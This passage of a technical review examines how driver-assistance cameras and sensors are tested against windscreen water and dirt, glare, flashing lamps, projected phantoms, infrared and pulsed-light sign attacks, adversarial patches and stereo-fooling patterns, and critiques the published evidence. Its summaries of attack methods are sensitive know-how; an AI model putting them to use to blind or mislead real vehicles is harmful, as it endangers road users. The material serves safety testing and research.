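Percentages of time can also look more precise than they are, because the hundreds of video frames from a single run share the same plate, road and light. Stowe and colleagues call their whole-car testing limited, and they put most of their effort into the first two stages. Their results are a good guide to which kinds of damage are worth testing, but much weaker evidence of how often a worn windscreen makes a production car fail.

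### Water on the windscreen

AAA tested four whole cars, with several runs per condition. They were the 2020 models of the Buick Enclave, Hyundai Santa Fe, Toyota RAV4 and Volkswagen Tiguan. Engineers mounted a tank and pump inside each car and sprayed one litre of water per minute over the whole windscreen, with the wipers at a middle speed.

By a rough calculation, a windscreen would collect that much water at 45 mph in rain of about 20 millimetres an hour, if the airflow carried no drops over the roof. That would be heavy rain, although AAA describes its test conditions as moderate. The spray reproduced only the water on the glass. The asphalt was dry, the air between the car and its target was clear, and no water reached the radar.

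In the braking test, each car approached a soft, stationary dummy car at 25 or 35 mph (40 or 56 km/h) while the driver took no action. The results exclude the Tiguan because the engineers learned only afterwards that its automatic braking used radar alone. Testers can avoid such wasted runs by checking which sensors the function uses before spraying anything. The table shows the number of runs in which each of the other cars hit the dummy.

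| Car | Speed | Clean glass | Water | Insects and dirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buick Enclave | 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| | 35 mph | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Hyundai Santa Fe | 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| | 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 25 mph | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| | 35 mph | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The headline figure, collisions in 33% of wet runs at 35 mph, comes from four collisions in twelve runs. The rate on clean glass at that speed was already 17%. The table shows that water made no clear difference to two of the cars but a large difference to the third, which these averages hide. The RAV4 hit the dummy in five of six wet runs and none of eight clean ones. If water had no effect and the order of the runs had been random, the chance of all its collisions falling in the wet runs would be one in 210. The order was not random,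 because the wet runs followed the clean ones, but it is hard to see what else would have changed so much between them.

The 17% collision rate for wet runs at 25 mph should be 20%, or two collisions in ten runs. The three cars made only ten wet runs at that speed because the engineers stopped testing the RAV4 after two collisions to avoid damaging it. The published 17% matches two out of twelve, which counts the two cancelled runs as if the car had stopped in time. If both had ended in collisions, the rate would have been 33%, the same as at 35 mph. AAA's results are therefore poor evidence that speed made the effect of water worse.

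The individual runs are more informative than the totals. In its worst wet run, the RAV4 warned of a collision 132 feet (40 metres) from the dummy and began to brake at 77 feet, both normal distances for that car on clean glass. It still hit the dummy at 22 mph, because it needed an average deceleration of about 5 m/s² to stop in time and managed only about 3. In another wet run, at 25 mph, the warning again came at the usual distance, but braking began at 24 feet instead of the usual 55 to 59.

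In both runs, something went wrong after the car had detected the obstacle, so a test that recorded only the first warning would have passed the car both times. Water or a wiper blade may have interrupted the camera's view and made the software less certain about the target, so that it delayed or eased the braking. Water on the tyres or brakes could also have weakened the braking, though it wouldn't explain why the braking started late. A full record of the deceleration would help to distinguish between these explanations.

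### Keeping the lane through water and insects

In the lane test, each car drove about 1,900 feet of marked lane at 45 mph (72 km/h) while the driver held the wheel lightly. Each of the four cars made four runs in each condition. With water on the glass, the cars crossed a lane marker in 11 of 16 runs (69%).

AAA gives no matching count for clean glass, so the water's share of the 69% is unknown. The descriptions of individual runs allow a rougher comparison, with cars leaving the lane altogether in one of 16 clean runs and six of 16 wet ones. In the other wet crossings, the cars presumably strayed over the line and came back.

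As with braking, results varied greatly between cars. The Tiguan left the lane in all four wet runs. The RAV4 left it in two wet runs, and also once with clean glass. The Buick swung from side to side in both conditions, but further and more often with water. The Hyundai kept somewhat further left than usual for the first half of the course, then returned to its normal line.

These cars did worse than the ones that Neumeister and Pape drove through artificial rain, which detected the lane lines in eight of nine runs. However, the two tests measured different things, and their amounts of water are hard to compare. Josh Van Wynsberghe, an engineer at AAA, told Grant that wipers can briefly block the camera and make a car lose track of the lane markers. A tester should therefore record the wiper setting as carefully as the water flow, and could run the wipers on dry glass as a control.

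Grant reports that none of the cars warned that the water had impaired their systems. The engineers had fitted a light sensor and a microphone to record any alerts from the cars.

To imitate insects and dirt, the engineers dipped a six-inch square stamp with a random pattern of spots into a concentrated mixture and pressed it onto the glass around the camera. No car hit the dummy in 24 runs. Cars left the lane in two of 16 runs, one more than with clean glass. AAA concluded that the dirt had minimal influence.

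For that amount of dirt, this is probably right, because small separate spots block only a little light from each direction and leave most of the picture sharp. But 24 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 12%, and the four runs of any one car at one speed are compatible with a rate of up to 53%. The engineers also tested only one density of spots and warned that a denser pattern might change the result. The stamp test provides no evidence about a thick film of winter mud.

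### Grading dirt so that another tester can repeat it

The stamp is a good idea because it puts the spots in the same places every time, but the amount of dirt in each spot still depends on how wet the mixture is and how hard someone presses. "One stamp of insects and dirt" is therefore only partly repeatable. To reproduce it, a second laboratory would need to know how much light got through.

The taxi company that plans to test mud at three severities can prepare the dirt away from the car. It sprays thin layers of muddy water onto clear acrylic plates, lets them dry, measures each plate, and mounts the chosen ones in the same holder in front of the camera. The clean control is a bare plate in that holder, because even clear acrylic reflects about 8% of the light. The company can store the plates and reuse them after the maker changes the software, but it should measure them before and after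 each session in case the mud has flaked.

Two measurements, transmission and haze, describe most films. Transmission is the share of light that passes through the plate. Haze is the share of the transmitted light that the plate scatters more than 2.5 degrees (the conventional threshold) from its original direction. A tinted plate and a dusty plate can both pass 60% of the light, and so get the same grade on a severity scale based on transmission alone, but the dusty one will reduce contrast far more.

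The effect of patchy dirt depends on the size of the patches as well as the area they cover. Suppose mud covers 30% of the glass. If it consists of fine grains, much smaller than the lens opening, every part of the picture loses about 30% of its light, with some scattering but little other change. If it forms a few lumps wider than the opening, some parts of the picture go black and others stay clear. The tester should photograph the plate beside a ruler and report both the covered area and the typical width of the patches.

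It also helps to photograph a black-and-white chart through each plate, using a camera with a similar lens at the same distance behind the plate. The drop in the chart's contrast combines all these effects in one number. Testers can use that number to compare different kinds of damage fairly. Labels such as "high" don't allow this, because a plate with high tint and a plate with high sandblasting may differ so much that the chart is easy to read through one and invisible through the other. If the tester picks a tinted plate and a scratched plate that reduce contrast equally, and the car fails with only one of them, then the kind of damage matters as well as the amount of contrast lost.

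The company still has to calibrate its plates against real taxis. It could photograph the chart through the windscreens of taxis coming off shift on several February evenings, then match the medium plate to a typical result and the heavy plate to one near the worst.

Water is harder to grade, because the drops form a new pattern in every run and the wipers keep changing it. A test with water therefore needs more runs than a test with a fixed plate to reach the same confidence. The tester can control the flow, nozzle, wiper speed and car speed, and can film the glass to record the drops.

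### Film that shifts the whole picture

Dirt and scratches degrade the picture, so a person looking at it can generally tell something is wrong. A transparent film that bends all the light by the same angle can leave the picture fairly clear but shift the camera's view to a different part of the scene. Marco Calipari and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich call this a perspective-shift attack. Their paper won a best-paper award at a vehicle-security conference in August 2026, and its abstract appears in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026).

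A camera cannot detect from a single ray of light that a film has bent it. The software calculates an object's direction from its position in the image, as if the light had travelled in a straight line. If the film bends the light by 20 degrees, a car 30 metres straight ahead appears about 10 metres to one side. Lidar makes the same error because it measures the distance correctly but assigns the echo to the direction the pulse had before the film bent it.

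The Munich team studied the effect in simulation, in the laboratory and on a research vehicle. A 20-degree shift significantly disrupted camera-based lane detection and lidar odometry, in which the car estimates its own movement by fitting successive scans together. But the object detectors' confidence scores hardly changed, even though the detected objects were now in the wrong places.

That combination makes the attack awkward to test for. Most of the component-level results on stickers and dirt measure missed objects or falling scores, and a car with shifted sensors appears normal by those measures. The tester has to compare each object's reported position with its surveyed position. If a production car doesn't reveal the positions it reports internally, the tester can only observe how it steers and brakes, with a safety driver ready to take over as soon as it turns.

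The abstract describes a car entering the opposite lane only as a potential result of the shift, so the evidence for the perception errors is stronger than the evidence for a dangerous manoeuvre. Neither comes from a production car. An attacker would also need physical access to the sensor to attach the film, and a car with several sensors might detect that one disagrees with the rest. The team proposes detecting the attack by looking for optical traces of the film or by checking whether the scene makes sense.

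Much smaller shifts also deserve a test, because they occur without an attacker. If a workshop leaves a camera 2 degrees out of line, the camera misplaces an object 30 metres away by about a metre, which is enough to put a parked car in the wrong lane. Stowe and colleagues examined this fault by comparing where a calibrated and a miscalibrated camera placed a stationary vehicle as the cameras wove past it. The grade for such a test is the angle of misalignment, which the tester can measure by placing a board at a surveyed point and comparing its position in the picture before and after the change.

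## Glare, flashing lamps and projected images

Light can spoil a camera's picture even when the windscreen is clean and nobody has altered the road. A low sun or an oncoming headlamp can do this, and a person can do it deliberately with a lamp or projector.

### How a low sun hides a pedestrian

A pixel's dynamic range is the ratio of the brightest light it can measure to the faintest. If a pixel can record at most 10,000 units of light and its electrical noise is 5 units, its dynamic range is 2,000. The sun's disc is hundreds of thousands of times brighter than a sunlit road, so a single exposure can't record both.

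Sun glare degrades a camera's image mostly through automatic exposure and lens flare. Pixels that point at the sun also saturate, meaning they reach their maximum value. The sun is only half a degree wide, though, while an adult 30 metres away is about 3 degrees tall, so saturation at the sun's disc alone would rarely hide a person.

A camera with automatic exposure shortens its exposure time when the picture as a whole is too bright. A pedestrian standing between the car and a low sun has their shaded side towards the camera. If the camera records 80 units of light from their coat and 240 from the road behind it, the difference of 160 is easy to detect. With an exposure one-sixteenth as long, it records 5 and 15, and the difference of 10 is only about twice the electrical noise.

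Lens flare is light that scatters inside the lens. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) explain in *PaniCar* that it can come from a bright source in the picture or just outside it, and that microscopic scratches from everyday use can cause it. Special coatings reduce flare but don't eliminate it. Like haze on a windscreen, flare reduces contrast by adding stray light to everything. If it adds 1,000 units to both the coat and the road in the example, their contrast falls from 0.5 to 0.07.

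The danger is not hypothetical, since American regulators have investigated Tesla crashes in sun glare.

### Making glare repeatable

Sun glare is hard to test with because the sun keeps moving. At the latitude of northern France, around the equinox, a setting sun drops by nearly 10 degrees an hour, so it moves by its own width in the three minutes between two runs. The tester can calculate its position in advance, choose a track that points the right way, and record the sun's height and its angle from the car's heading for every run. A good baseline is the same approach in the same direction earlier in the afternoon, because driving the other way would also change the background. These baseline runs all come before the glare runs, so the two can't be mixed in random order, which makes it especially important to repeat the whole session on several days.

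Lamps are easier to control. In the July 2026 version of the headlamp test described earlier, Euro NCAP has the pedestrian dummy cross from either side of the road at night, under standard streetlights. To isolate the effect of the headlamps, a tester should also run the scene with them off, because the stopped car carrying them may itself make the dummy harder to detect. In another test, Euro NCAP uses a car in the same position as visual clutter.

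A working draft of Euro NCAP's 2026 test matrix, published by Palao, Schram and colleagues in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, also includes low sun for almost every type of frontal collision. However, the glare section of the July 2026 test conditions covers only headlamps, so it gives testers no ready-made layout for low sun.

To measure glare, the tester places a light meter where the camera sits, facing forward, and records the reading in lux. The record should also include the angle between the lamp and the pedestrian, as seen from the camera, because a lamp close to the pedestrian's outline interferes more with detection than the same amount of light from the side.

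A second, fixed-exposure camera behind the same windscreen also helps, because the tester can use it to count the saturated pixels and measure the contrast between the dummy and its background in each run. These measurements show whether two runs had similar glare, though they don't reproduce what the car's own camera recorded.

A tester who has access to the objects that the car's camera reports can measure the effect on detection directly. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* describes this approach for a production-grade camera and radar. It compares detection range and errors in position and speed with and without added difficulties such as darkness. The same measures would suit a test of glare.

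### Emergency lamps in the dark

Flashing lamps make flare come and go. Feldman and colleagues studied them because Teslas with Autopilot engaged had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented crashes. Investigators had identified driver distraction as a primary cause, but the technical causes were unclear.

The researchers used the cameras of seven driver-assistance products, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3, to film a parked car with emergency lamps on its roof, first with the lamps off and then on. They ran the footage through four openly available detectors. In the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lamps off. With the lamps on, the confidence of at least three detectors repeatedly fell below 0.4. One detector gave the car a score of 0.98 in a frame with the lamps off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

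Filming all the lamps-off footage first is a weak design, since something else might have changed halfway through. But in a further recording, the confidence scores rose and fell at the same rate as the lamps' light, which the researchers had measured separately with a light sensor. That match is hard to explain unless the lamps were affecting the scores.

The type of lamp made a large difference. One detector found the car with at least 0.9 confidence in about 90% of frames with a blue set, but its confidence was below 0.4 in about 20% of frames with a red and blue set. A tester should therefore use the lamps that local emergency services fit, in every flashing mode.

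Darkness also affected detection. The researchers filmed another car every 15 minutes as evening fell, and one detector's lowest score with the lamps on dropped from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in full darkness. A score of 0.59 would still pass many detection thresholds, so flashing lamps don't always prevent a detector from detecting a car in the dark.

Feldman and colleagues also added three tracking programs to one of the detectors, and none removed the fluctuations. Tracking therefore may not cover gaps in detection, although a carmaker could set its own tracker to hold an object for longer.

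The tests used real driver-assistance cameras but not the cars' own detection software, and no car had to brake. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't establish what caused the Tesla crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment fell outside its bug bounty programme.

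A track test could fill the gap by having a car approach a soft dummy vehicle in separate runs with its emergency lamps flashing, steadily lit and off. Beforehand, the person in charge should ask whether anyone in the crew has photosensitive epilepsy.

### Rows read one after another

Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which means the sensor exposes and reads its rows in turn, usually from top to bottom. If the light changes in the meantime, some rows receive more of it than others, and horizontal stripes appear in the picture. Flicker can cause these stripes even when it is too fast for people to notice.

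*Invisible Perturbations* (2020) describes making stripes with lamps that light the scene, while *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) describes making them by shining a bright light, such as a laser, into the lens. A camera with a global shutter exposes all its rows together, so it doesn't produce these stripes.

Making a moving car misread a sign for several seconds is much harder than putting stripes on one picture. The stripes tend to drift through the picture, and the sign moves and grows as the car approaches, so the software may classify the sign differently in each frame. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, addressed this with a lamp near the sign and equipment that tracked the approaching vehicle and adjusted the light.

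Researchers tested a camera that the Chinese company Baidu uses in the reference design for its Apollo driving system. In outdoor tests, a research classifier misread the sign in up to 94% of frames as the vehicle passed. The success rate reached 97% when the researchers tried to produce a particular wrong answer, but this required clamping a sensor to the camera's power cable. The light barely affected the software that locates signs, so the system still found a sign and then misread it.

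The test used a real camera and a real road, but the classifier did not come from a production car. An attacker needs to know details of the camera and have access to the sign-reading network. Covering the sign would be much easier, although an attacker can switch a lamp off.

Ordinary lamps can cause a milder form of the same problem. Many LED traffic lights and electronic signs flicker too fast for drivers to see, and a camera may capture them while they are dark. A tester should film the track's lamps before the first run to avoid mistaking their flicker for the effect of a manipulation.

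### Several exposures merged into one picture

Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them into one picture, a technique called high dynamic range, or HDR. A short exposure records the bright sky and a long one records the dark road. The merging software relies on the light staying the same from one exposure to the next.

*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a pulsed lamp can exploit this merging of long and short exposures. If the long exposure lasts 16 times as long as the short one, an unsaturated pixel in steady light collects 16 times as much light during the long exposure. A pulse of light that arrives only during the long exposure changes this ratio. The software might then reject the long exposure as too bright and rely on the short one, in which the road is almost black. This is only one plausible explanation,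 because camera makers keep their merging methods secret and the researchers could observe only the finished pictures.

The tests covered seven cameras, indoors in low light, 2 metres from the lamp. The controls were a steady light as strong at the camera as the pulsed lamp, and a lamp that flashed at random rates. The table shows how often the pulsed lamp made the picture at least 80% darker than each control did.

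| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashes |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% of frames | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ, single exposures | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% |

Both controls lit the room, so a picture could be 80% darker than the control and still be about as bright as one taken without a lamp. The typical brightness of the Wyze security camera's pictures was 11.2 units with no lamp, 68.2 in steady light and 9.0 under the pulsed lamp, so the pulses left the picture about 20% darker than it was with no lamp. Pointing a lamp at a camera would normally brighten the picture, so even this drop supports the idea that timing matters. The Wyze also switched on its own night lighting in all ten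 trials with the pulsed lamp and in none of the 20 control trials.

The iPhone's results show why testers shouldn't rely on averages. Half its frames were almost black compared with those taken in steady light, yet its median brightness more than tripled. The onn camera didn't go dark, but the contrast between the target and its background in its images fell by almost half.

The Raspberry Pi HQ, which took single exposures, lost at least half its brightness in 27 to 30% of frames, so pulsed light can disturb even a camera that does not merge exposures. The most severe and most frequent failures occurred in cameras that process several exposures, but these were compared with only one single-exposure camera, so merging may not explain all of the difference.

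Distance and daylight severely limit the effect. On the iPhone, the typical change in brightness fell by about 80% when the researchers moved the lamp from 2 metres to 8. It almost disappeared when they raised the room lighting to 239 lux, which is dimmer than most offices. In a simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, which a car covers in 0.7 seconds at 50 km/h.

The eighth camera was a comma 3X, the device that runs OpenPilot. Domeke and colleagues fitted it in a parked car outdoors and placed the lamp 3 metres away. Without the lamp, the screen showed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but with the lamp it showed no path. The area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 91%. A pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter instead, amid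 glare and flare.

The only control in this part of the study was a switched-off lamp, with no steady light for comparison. Any bright lamp 3 metres from the camera might have removed the path from the screen, so the test doesn't show that merged exposures caused the failure. The researchers didn't observe OpenPilot's internal decisions, and they say their results don't establish a failure of object detection or vehicle control. The natural next test would use a moving car on a closed track and include both the steady and the randomly flashing lamp.

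### Infrared and reflected light on signs

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. Most cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some carmakers leave the filter out to improve night vision. Infrared light on a sign usually appears as a purple or magenta patch in images from cameras without the filter.

In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) attacked two kinds of research sign-reading system by reflecting infrared laser light off stop signs and speed limit signs. They tested the attack with four unfiltered cameras. It succeeded up to 100% of the time indoors with everything stationary, and at least 80.5% of the time outdoors from a moving vehicle. The vehicle went no faster than 13 km/h, so the test gives little evidence of how long the effect would last at normal road speeds.

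More recently, in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) replaced the laser with a bar of ordinary infrared LEDs spinning in front of a sign. The bar turns so fast that the sign stays visible through it, while an unfiltered camera records a glowing disc or part of one. They tested this with one camera module, at distances of 5 to 20 metres, and 12 research models, but no vehicle.

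One classifier misread the stop sign in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance. For a 30 km/h sign, two classifiers misread 77 to 99.5% of frames at 10 metres but no more than 17% at 5 metres. Recognising a speed limit sign at 5 metres may be soon enough, but a car travelling at 50 km/h that first recognised a stop sign at that distance would reach it in about a third of a second, far too late to stop.

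The study included a good control. When the large bar spun with its LEDs off, both classifiers read every sign correctly, so the bar itself didn't cause the errors. The attack doesn't work in bright daylight because the camera's exposure is too short to record a full turn.

An infrared filter would counter both methods but somewhat reduce night vision. Testers should therefore ask the maker whether the camera has one before planning such a test. Sato and colleagues cite earlier work in which Tesla Model 3 cameras had no such filter. Infrared tests also need stricter eye protection than tests with visible light, because people don't blink or look away from a beam they can't see. An ordinary light meter won't reveal the danger either, because it is designed to match the sensitivity of the human eye.

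Visible light can alter a sign's appearance with much simpler equipment. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80. A window could presumably cast a similar patch of light by accident. Gupta and Passerone also describe reflective patches that are inconspicuous by day but reflect a car's headlights at night. Anyone checking a sign for tampering should therefore look at it both in daylight and in the dark with headlights on.

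### Projected people and signs on billboards

A projector or an electronic billboard can show a car an object that isn't there. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) reported that a Tesla Model X braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road. The car also stopped in the middle of a road after a stop sign appeared for a fraction of a second in a billboard advertisement. A Mobileye 630, an aftermarket warning system, gave false notices about projected signs. An earlier version of the paper reported that such an image could also make a car steer into the oncoming lane.

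Unlike most of the light experiments, these tests recorded the behaviour of a complete production car. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla's software treated a doubtful object as real as a precaution, even when radar and ultrasonic sensors hadn't detected it. This policy is reasonable when a pedestrian is hard to see, but it also allows a picture to stop the car. The tests covered two generations of Tesla computer in the Model X, and Tesla has since replaced both. The results are therefore a good reason to test phantoms on a current car, but only weak evidence of how it would react.

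Projectors work best at night because they can only add light. If a projector adds as much light to the road as the street lamps do, the bright parts of its image are twice as bright as the surrounding road at night. When daylight is a few thousand times stronger than the street lighting, the same image brightens the road by less than 0.1%. Billboards don't have this limitation because they are made to be readable by day.

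A phantom test needs two controls. The first is a plain white image of the same brightness, because the car might brake for the glare. The second is a soft pedestrian dummy in the same place, to confirm that the car would brake for a real obstacle there. Each run can also provide its own baseline. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, the researchers projected false lane lines onto a test track but switched the projector on only partway through each run, so they could compare the car's behavior before and after.

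## Hiding and disguising obstacles

Projected phantoms make a car react to something that isn't there, but it is usually more dangerous for the car to miss a real person or vehicle in its lane, or to misjudge the distance to them. Testers try to cause these errors by covering part of the obstacle, putting a pattern on it, or painting it to resemble open road.

### Covering part of a pedestrian

Pedestrians are often partly hidden from view. In *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) cite an analysis of a large American dataset in which more than 70% of the pedestrians were partly hidden in at least one frame. They then ran seven openly available detectors on 820 people, sorted by the share of the body hidden, to measure how detection changes as that share increases.

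The detectors generally found most people until about half the body was hidden, and then found markedly fewer. RetinaNet began to fail at about 30%. Two others performed well up to 60%, but they made roughly 100 times as many false detections as some of the other detectors. In one picture of a partly hidden person, one of those two made 84 detections, 83 of them wrong. The correct one scored only about 0.2, so a car that discards low-scoring detections would miss that person.

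Detection also depends on which part of the body is covered. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians photographed in European cities. The detectors missed people with a hidden hip, knee or ankle 21.1 percentage points more often than people with that joint in view. The gap was 12.2 points for upper-body joints and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose. A typical hard case is a person standing behind a parked car with only the upper body and head showing.

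The figure for the head is probably too low for cases where something covers the head. The dataset counts an eye as hidden when the person is facing away, so many of the heads counted as hidden were visible from behind. The joints also aren't independent, since whatever hides a knee usually hides the ankle too.

In *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026), a detector trained and tested on German road scenes missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. But the hidden pedestrians were also further away, at 16.9 metres on average compared with 13.2, so part of the difference may come from their smaller size in the image. On a test track, the tester can hold the distance constant and change only the cover.

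### Grading the cover on a dummy

"Heavily occluded" isn't a usable grade because datasets define it differently. Gilroy and colleagues found that the term covers pedestrians who are 35 to 75% hidden in one dataset, but only those more than 80% hidden in another. Their own method divides the body into parts, works out which are visible and adds up the visible surface area.

A tester can do something similar with a soft dummy by photographing it from the camera's position, with and without the cover, and comparing the visible areas. The tester needs to state the distance for each photograph, because the hidden share changes as the car approaches. Suppose a board 90 centimetres high stands 2 metres in front of a dummy 1.8 metres tall, and the camera is 1.3 metres above the road. From 30 metres away, the board hides the lowest 48% of the dummy's height. From 5 metres, it hides only 35%, because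 the camera's line of sight over the board is steeper. Fixing the cover to the dummy keeps the share nearly constant.

The cover's material matters if the test car has radar. A thin plastic board can hide the dummy's legs from the camera while letting most of the radar signal through, whereas a parked car blocks both the camera's view and the radar. The board is better for studying the camera's contribution, and the parked car is better for finding out what would happen on a street.

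Testers should also record what hides an obstacle. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) separates pedestrians hidden by objects from those hidden by other pedestrians, and treats some misses in crowds as doubtful errors. The car still has a reason to brake if its detector merges two people standing together into one box, but it may have none if the detector misses a child behind a bin.

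### Patterned patches on vehicles and clothing

A patterned patch can lower a detector's confidence while leaving most of the obstacle in view. Software computes the pattern much as it does for a sticker on a sign. Vehicles and people are harder to disguise than signs because a car may see them from any side. At a junction, a car approaching from the side can't see a flat patch on the back of a lorry, and a pattern printed on a shirt distorts as the fabric folds when its wearer walks. A wrap that repeats the pattern over the whole vehicle covers more angles but takes far more material.

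An outside tester needs a patch that works on an unknown detector. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed one patch against two dissimilar detectors at once, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested it on a third, SSD. They pasted it digitally onto objects in a large collection of everyday photographs. The table gives each detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

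| Patch on the objects | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| Plain white | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| Random noise | 60.1 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Older pattern, computed on YOLOv5 only | 25.2 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| New pattern, computed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

The plain patches in this table show that the pattern did much more harm than covering the same area. Even the choice between grey and white changed the result by up to five points. On SSD, which was not used in the design, the new pattern scored 20 points below the white patch. The older pattern came within about five points of the new one, so designing on two models helped only modestly.

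Zhu and colleagues present an adaptive weighting of the two models as a main contribution, but removing it changed the scores by less than half a point. Removing the penalty that keeps the pattern smooth weakened the attack far more, by 8.5 points on Faster R-CNN. A tester could probably reproduce the effect without the weighting.

The evidence is weaker for tests closer to real driving. In the driving simulator CARLA, the researchers put patches on the backs and sides of trucks and sampled images from several viewpoints. The detectors misplaced some bounding boxes and reported objects that didn't exist, but no simulated car had to respond. The researchers also printed patches and filmed them on vehicles outdoors and on people indoors. They report "high attack success rates" for these physical tests but give no numbers, so the tests show that the patches can still work when printed, but not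 how often.

The natural next step is to test the patterned cover from the taxi company's plan on a track. A car may also brake for an obstacle that its detector can't identify, if another part of the system senses something solid in the way. Whether it brakes in time depends on how well it measures distance.

### How a fence can confuse a stereo camera

A single camera can estimate distance from an object's apparent size, or with a network that has learned what near and far surfaces look like. The two methods can disagree when something partly hides the object. For one half-hidden pedestrian, Onyenweaku and colleagues got 20.8 metres from the person's height in the image but 13.6 metres from a depth network, which had measured the object in front. They used this disagreement as a warning that a pedestrian is partly hidden. Given one heavily hidden pedestrian and one visible one, this method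 picked out the hidden one 91% of the time.

A stereo camera avoids some of this guesswork by using two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. The distance follows from:

distance = focal length × camera spacing / shift

Suppose the cameras are 30 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A fence 10 metres away then shifts by 1,000 × 0.3 / 10, or 30 pixels, between the two images. If its railings are 10 centimetres apart, they appear 10 pixels apart in each image. Every railing looks like the next, so the software may match one with its neighbour and measure a shift of 20 or 40 pixels instead of 30. It would then place the fence 15 or 7.5 metres away.

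Driving closer doesn't necessarily correct the error. At 5 metres, the true shift is 60 pixels and the railings are 20 pixels apart, so the same mistake gives a shift of 40 pixels and a distance of 7.5 metres, which is still 50% too far.

With perfectly even railings, the right match and the wrong ones look equally good, so tiny differences determine which one the system picks. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to stereo cameras' calibration and the way they divide a scene into pixels. For example, the edge of a stripe may fall in the middle of a pixel in one image and between two pixels in the other, which can make a wrong match look slightly better than the right one.

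The researchers tested two standard matching programs, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with lidar, and two commercial cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, simple repeating patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres further away or 12 metres closer, though typical errors were smaller. The difference between the two figures fits the geometry, since a match that is off by one stripe produces a bigger error when it makes an obstacle look further away than when it makes one look closer.

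University of Florida researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of the vehicle appear too close (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). In a real driving setting, the attack lasted half a second and triggered emergency braking in a widely used automated-driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack was feasible at speeds of up to 40 km/h, at which a car travels 5.6 metres in half a second. An obstacle that seems 20 metres too far away could be more dangerous than one that seems too close, because the car might start braking too late.

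Earlier work suggests some caution about printed versions. Many stereo attacks altered the left and right images separately. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (Liu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) calls this impractical because both cameras view the same physical object. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that simply repeating a computed texture worked in digital images but worked poorly in print. This finding may not contradict the newer result, which exploited the camera's own sampling and used a projector in the vehicle test, but it does mean that a tester can't assume every striped board will work.

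Before trying a special pattern, the tester could drive towards a real fence or a slatted shutter, because the Florida team warns that such errors can occur naturally. A plain board is a poor control because it has almost nothing for the software to match. A board with irregular speckles is better because each part of it looks different. The test is relevant only if the car measures distance with a stereo pair of cameras. Subaru has long used one for driver assistance, but many other carmakers rely on a single forward camera, often with radar.

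### Mark Rober's painted wall

A flat picture can also create false depth without repetition. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected almost 3,000 scenes containing illusions such as flat artwork that looks three-dimensional. The illusions fooled leading depth networks, including ones that used two or more views. Extra views should reveal a flat surface, but a network may also rely on what scenes usually look like.

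The best-known test of this kind on a car appears in a March 2025 video by Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer. He drove a Tesla Model Y at a foam wall painted to look like the road behind it, and the car went straight through. A Lexus prototype that the company Luminar had fitted with lidar stopped. The Tesla passed three of the video's six tests and the Lexus passed all six, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025), an article on a site for Tesla owners.

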